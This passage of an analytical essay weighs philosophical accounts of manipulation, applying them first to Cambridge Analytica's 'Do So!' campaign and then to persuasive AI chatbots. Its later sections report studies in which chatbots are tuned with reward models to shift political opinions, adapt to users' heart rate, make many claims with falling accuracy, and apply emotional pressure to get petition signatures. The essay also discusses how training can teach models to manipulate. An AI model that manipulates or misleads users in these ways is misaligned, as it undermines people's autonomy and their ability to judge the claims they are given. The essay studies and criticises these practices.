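A young woman who did not vote because she was tired of corrupt politicians might still defend that decision today. Pham and colleagues accept this, and think the campaign need not have seriously reduced any particular person's autonomy. They argue that it manipulated the group. They adapt Klenk's careless-influence account by replacing the individual with a group, so that the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals reasons for the group to act as intended. They call the manipulation emergent when it cannot be reduced to the manipulation of individuals. Emergent manipulation does not depend on which members respond, and it works through things that only groups can do, such as mobilising.

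In stochastic manipulation, a campaign reaches a great many people in the expectation of changing the behaviour of only a few. Those few can be enough to change the result. Suppose side A leads side B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. A campaign reaches 400,000 of A's voters, and 3% of them, or 12,000, stay at home. A now has 493,000 votes and loses by 2,000, although 97% of the people the campaign reached did not change their behaviour. Any 10,001 of the 400,000 would have been enough, so the organisers can plan to change the result without planning to change any particular person's mind.

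Another form, fragmented manipulation, conceals the central source of a message. People receive the message from someone closer to them, such as a social media influencer they trust, and it appears to belong to a real movement. Pham and colleagues think "Do So!" was both stochastic and fragmented. They say the same of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran American social media pages with names like "Blacktivist" and "Secured Borders" around the 2016 election.

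They argue that such campaigns threaten the legitimacy of elections because a democracy as a whole needs something like autonomy. Suppose the members of an assembly all want to build a school and would all contribute, but rumours of free-riders make them doubt one another, so they vote the school down. Every member has acted reasonably, but the assembly is alienated from its own decision. Pham and colleagues make a similar argument about Trinidad, where each young abstainer might endorse her choice but young voters as a group could not endorse theirs. The Russian campaign, in their view, did further damage by weakening trust in institutions such as the news media. Governments need these institutions to justify policies to the public, and a government's legitimacy depends partly on responding to well-founded beliefs about what should be done.

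The comparison with the assembly is loose. Nix said the abstainers were following a fashion, and nothing suggests that they distrusted one another. Young voters also did not share a single interest, because some of them supported the party that won. Pham and colleagues call the campaign manipulative because it was indifferent to the group's interest in voting, but their definition concerns reasons for doing what the manipulator wants, which here was to abstain. Corruption might be a reason to abstain, as Nix's defence implies. To answer him, they have to rely on his earlier sales talk, in which he said he chose the message because he thought young people were "lazy" and did not care about politics.

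Any party that posts leaflets also reaches many people in order to sway a few. Small effects matter when a campaign reaches so many people, but the wrong must come from something else, and the obvious candidate is concealment.

Susser and colleagues can also condemn "Do So!". *Online Manipulation* does not require manipulation to be targeted, so a hidden influence on a whole generation still counts. The case closely resembles their example of an alcohol lobby secretly paying for the warnings on cigarette packets. Young Trinidadians had reason to assume that the movement came from people like themselves and opposed all politicians equally. If Nix's account is right, one party's consultants were running it to hurt the other party. Naming the sponsor on the posters would have removed only part of the deception, because a young PNM supporter would still not have known that the plan relied on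 her staying at home while her Indo-Caribbean neighbours voted.

This makes it harder to believe that the campaign barely affected individual autonomy. Someone who abstained to defy every politician, and later learned that she had been helping one party, might well reject her reason for abstaining. Even among the 97% in the invented election, the campaign may have made some hesitate before voting, and Susser and colleagues hold that a hidden influence on how people decide is enough to undermine their autonomy.

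But the hidden-influence account does not explain everyone's complaint. The 12,000 abstainers are little more than 1% of the million voters, and the campaign would have harmed them just as much if A had been 100,000 votes ahead and had won anyway. A also had 105,000 supporters whom the campaign never reached. Nobody interfered with their decisions, and they all voted, yet they lost an election they would otherwise have won. Their complaint is about the election itself, and Pham and colleagues are right that no study of individual minds would reveal it.

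Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, also look beyond the individual, but their main concern is power. They discuss the use of AI to analyse people's data and target attempts to change their behaviour. They too write of "stochastic manipulation", and argue that it does not gravely wrong the individuals it sways, because an attempt that is unlikely to succeed shows less disrespect. This is doubtful, since a fraudster who empties one person's bank account does not wrong her much less because a million other people ignored the same email. Benn and Lazar are more persuasive when they argue that these tools give a few people power over whole populations without legitimate authority.

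They add that the mere belief in such power does damage. Suppose some citizens might be Cylons, the humanoid robots of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, and a central controller could reprogram them at any time. It would be hard to debate in good faith with a neighbour who might be one, even if Cylons were rare. If this is right, Nix's boasts could have harmed electorates whether or not his methods worked, because they encouraged people to think their opponents' votes were not really their own.

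## Do these accounts fit AI systems that persuade?

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which party has the better housing policy, and the company running the chatbot has instructed it to favour one side. The chatbot only has to answer her question and can then reply to every doubt she raises, whereas Cambridge Analytica would have needed harvested data, a guess at her personality and a paid advertisement to reach her. Susser and colleagues wrote in 2019, before such chatbots were in general use, and their conditions for manipulation fit some parts of this case much better than others.

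### What the voter does not know

When a user knows she is talking to a machine, its influence is hidden only if she is unaware of something else. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, distinguish secrecy of intent from secrecy of means. A social media company hides only its means if people know that it wants to keep them on its site, but not that its software does this by recommending posts that are more and more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.

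A chatbot's operator can hide either, but hidden intent is easier to judge. By the standard Susser and colleagues apply to cigarette packets, an influence is hidden if it defeats an assumption people reasonably make. People who consult a general-purpose assistant reasonably assume it is not working for a candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives an example from persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny in which someone asks about dinner and the chatbot mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A campaign that runs a chatbot under its own name does not hide this intent.

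Whether the means are hidden is harder to judge, because almost nobody understands how a chatbot arrives at its words. If that were enough to make an influence hidden, even an accurate answer about polling hours would count. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If it is the last, any AI-written message that lacks a label is manipulative. Susser and colleagues can avoid this result because they count an influence as manipulation only if someone meant it to be hidden. But a chatbot may manipulate people without anyone intending it to.

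### Manipulation that nobody planned

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how this could happen. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and some of it, including novels, shows people manipulating one another. Later training can make things worse. Developers often ask people to rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. If the raters prefer an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong, the model will tend to adopt that tone, even though no designer chose it.

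Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so improves its score in training. It has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. A system can have an incentive without intent, because a poorly trained system may never act on its incentives. A system that tries things at random may also manipulate someone once by accident, so the researchers use intent to pick out systems that manipulate reliably. They stress that this use of the term implies nothing about whether a machine has a mind and does not excuse the designers.

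They keep much of the 2019 account. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation and treat deception as one form of it. They drop the requirement that a human being intend the influence, and do not give vulnerability its own heading. They do not settle on a definition, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure a system's intent.

They also argue that someone who knows about an influence but does not assent to it is being coerced. This can't be right in general. A voter who dislikes a campaign chatbot's arguments can close the window, so she has more than one acceptable option and isn't being coerced.

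Klenk's account requires neither hiddenness nor human intention. His test is indifference to revealing reasons, which software can meet without intending anything. His example is software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one. That version may trick customers, even though the site's owner only asked for whatever sold best.

Klenk treated chatbots optimised for influence as a future possibility. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built some for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model", a second AI system that predicted how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

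This procedure doesn't check whether a reply gives the user a reason, so it seems a clear case of manipulation on Klenk's view. But in the open-source models, where the method worked best, the chosen replies also contained more factual claims. A procedure that doesn't check for reasons may still produce many of them. Klenk warns that his criterion might make all generative AI manipulative, which would not help distinguish good uses from bad. He suggests comparing a system's reply with the one it would have given if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a large difference as a sign of manipulation.

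Susser and colleagues might try to cover persuasive AI systems with their idea of a manipulative practice. A company that rewards a chatbot for changing minds, and never checks how it does so, could reasonably expect some of the chatbot's methods to be underhand. But to cover a company that is merely reckless, they would have to relax their requirement that someone intend the influence to be hidden.

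### Weaknesses revealed in conversation

Vulnerability and targeting are easier to apply to AI systems. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) adapts the three marks from the 2019 account to classify manipulation in conversations with chatbots. It does not require all three, so influence can count as manipulation without being hidden. One of its examples of hidden intent is a chatbot that offers to help while trying to sell the user something more expensive.

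A chatbot fits every reply, to some degree, to the person it is talking with. A voter who tells it that she lies awake worrying about burglars gives it better information than Kogan could estimate from her Facebook likes. She shares this willingly, though probably not for a campaign to use. The limits on data collection that Susser and colleagues recommend would do little here, because the chatbot needs no stored profile.

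A chatbot could also respond to things she never mentions. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the headset sent the chatbot measurements of their heart rate and pupils. Participants did not know this during the first two of their four conversations, when they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 if it had the measurements and 2.33 if it did not. Over all four, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

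This is close to what the 2019 account describes, a hidden influence that follows one person's reactions from moment to moment. But the evidence is weak. The study had few participants, and when the chatbot received the measurements, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions may have caused some of the effect.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but they found no clear evidence that its effect on opinions had changed. The disclosure always came halfway through, so they could not separate its effects from those of having had more conversations.

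### How much does personal information add?

Much larger experiments suggest that giving a chatbot information about the user in advance makes it little more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also varied the chatbots' information, training and instructions.

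| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| A reward model to choose the replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

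The personal information included participants' initial opinions and how they explained them. Some versions also used nine other details, such as age, gender and party. No method of using this information added more than one point. By contrast, the reward model raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, making the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

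Results from other studies are mixed. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation decisive, and cites a finding by Salvi and colleagues (2025) that it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But that figure compares GPT-4 given personal information with human debaters who had none, so it combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a person with a machine.

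A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections. As Science News reports, more than 2,300 Americans rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in late summer 2024 and then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. The effect was about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. The American conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote.

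The chatbots in Lin's first three experiments personalised their answers, and an analysis after the fact ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that a fourth experiment added a comparison group without personalised answers, and counts the fourth experiment's result, along with the 77,000-person study, as evidence that personalisation was ineffective.

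If these results are right, the Cambridge Analytica case draws attention to the wrong part of the process. Critics worried about what the firm knew about each voter, but with a chatbot, who trains the system and what they tell it to do seem to matter more. A campaign could build a persuasive chatbot without harvesting anybody's profile.

This conclusion has limits. A chatbot without advance information can still read what the user writes, so the figure of 0.43 measures what a profile adds to a conversation, not the effect of adapting to someone during one. The profiles in the largest study also left out personality scores, which were Cambridge Analytica's speciality.

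Campaigns also use data to decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test. Participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. A campaign would have to find people who were willing to talk and open to persuasion. SCL's voter database might have been more useful for that than for matching ads to voters' personalities.

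### Persuasion by volume

The chatbots became more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI systems with human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

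The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

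In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

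This may not count as deception, which usually requires an intention to make someone believe something false. The falsehoods also do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both the 2025 *Science* paper and Lin's study, told Science News that a chatbot that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

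Klenk compares generative AI to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", someone who does not care whether what they say is true. That description fits the experiments better than "liar" does. But a campaign that runs a chatbot is much closer to deceiving voters if it knows its instructions produce more false claims and uses them anyway without disclosing this.

It is also hard to call the result rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which cites Susser and colleagues, holds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's rational scrutiny. In the contest with the debaters, however, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. The false claims withstood scrutiny because people could not tell them from the true ones. A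 useful test would have to include whether the target had a fair chance to check the evidence, and few people could check 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes.

Even if every claim were true, it would matter why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations that their data cannot separate. One is that each claim may add a little to the case, which would be ordinary rational persuasion. Another is that people may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Someone who relied on that habit would be exploiting a decision-making vulnerability, and would not need a profile of each person to do so, since most people probably share it.

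Another possibility is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. This would help explain why personal information adds so little, since a chatbot does not need to pick the argument that will move a voter if it can give her all of them.

Getting people to act may be different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of their two experiments, talking to a persuasive chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The most effective way to get signatures, which increased signing by 23.7 points, was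 to let the chatbot combine facts with other techniques, such as stirring emotions, making gradually larger requests and getting people to imagine regretting not signing.

The effect on signing the petition was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This matters for elections because campaigns often try to affect turnout among people whose opinions they already know, as Nix said his firm did in Trinidad. Experiments that measure only opinions could miss that kind of influence. Such experiments may also understate the role of emotional pressure, although all the techniques in the petition study worked fairly well.

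### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 forbids systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

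The Act's preamble covers both techniques that people are unaware of and techniques that they notice but still cannot control or resist, so manipulation need not be hidden to count. This is closer to Klenk's view than to the 2019 account, and the Act might cover an advertisement like the ones that wore down Zaire.

Intention matters less here than it does for Susser and colleagues. A system can fall under either ban because of its objective or its effect, and according to the preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. But people could still dispute whether the word "purposefully" covers a chatbot that learned a manipulative technique in training without anyone asking for it.

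The Act defines vulnerability much more narrowly than Susser and colleagues do. They include personality traits and passing emotions, whereas the Act lists only age, disability and social or economic situation. Exploiting a voter's neuroticism would therefore not be enough to bring a chatbot under the second ban, and a regulator would have to show that it used a technique covered by the first.

The biggest difference is that Susser and colleagues think a hidden influence can harm a voter without changing her vote. The Act's first ban applies only if the technique leads, or is meant to lead, to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and the likely harm must be significant. It would probably not cover a chatbot that made her feel four points warmer towards a candidate. The Act also covers harm to groups, which might include an electorate, but a regulator would still have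 to show that changing a few votes in a hundred significantly harmed the other voters.
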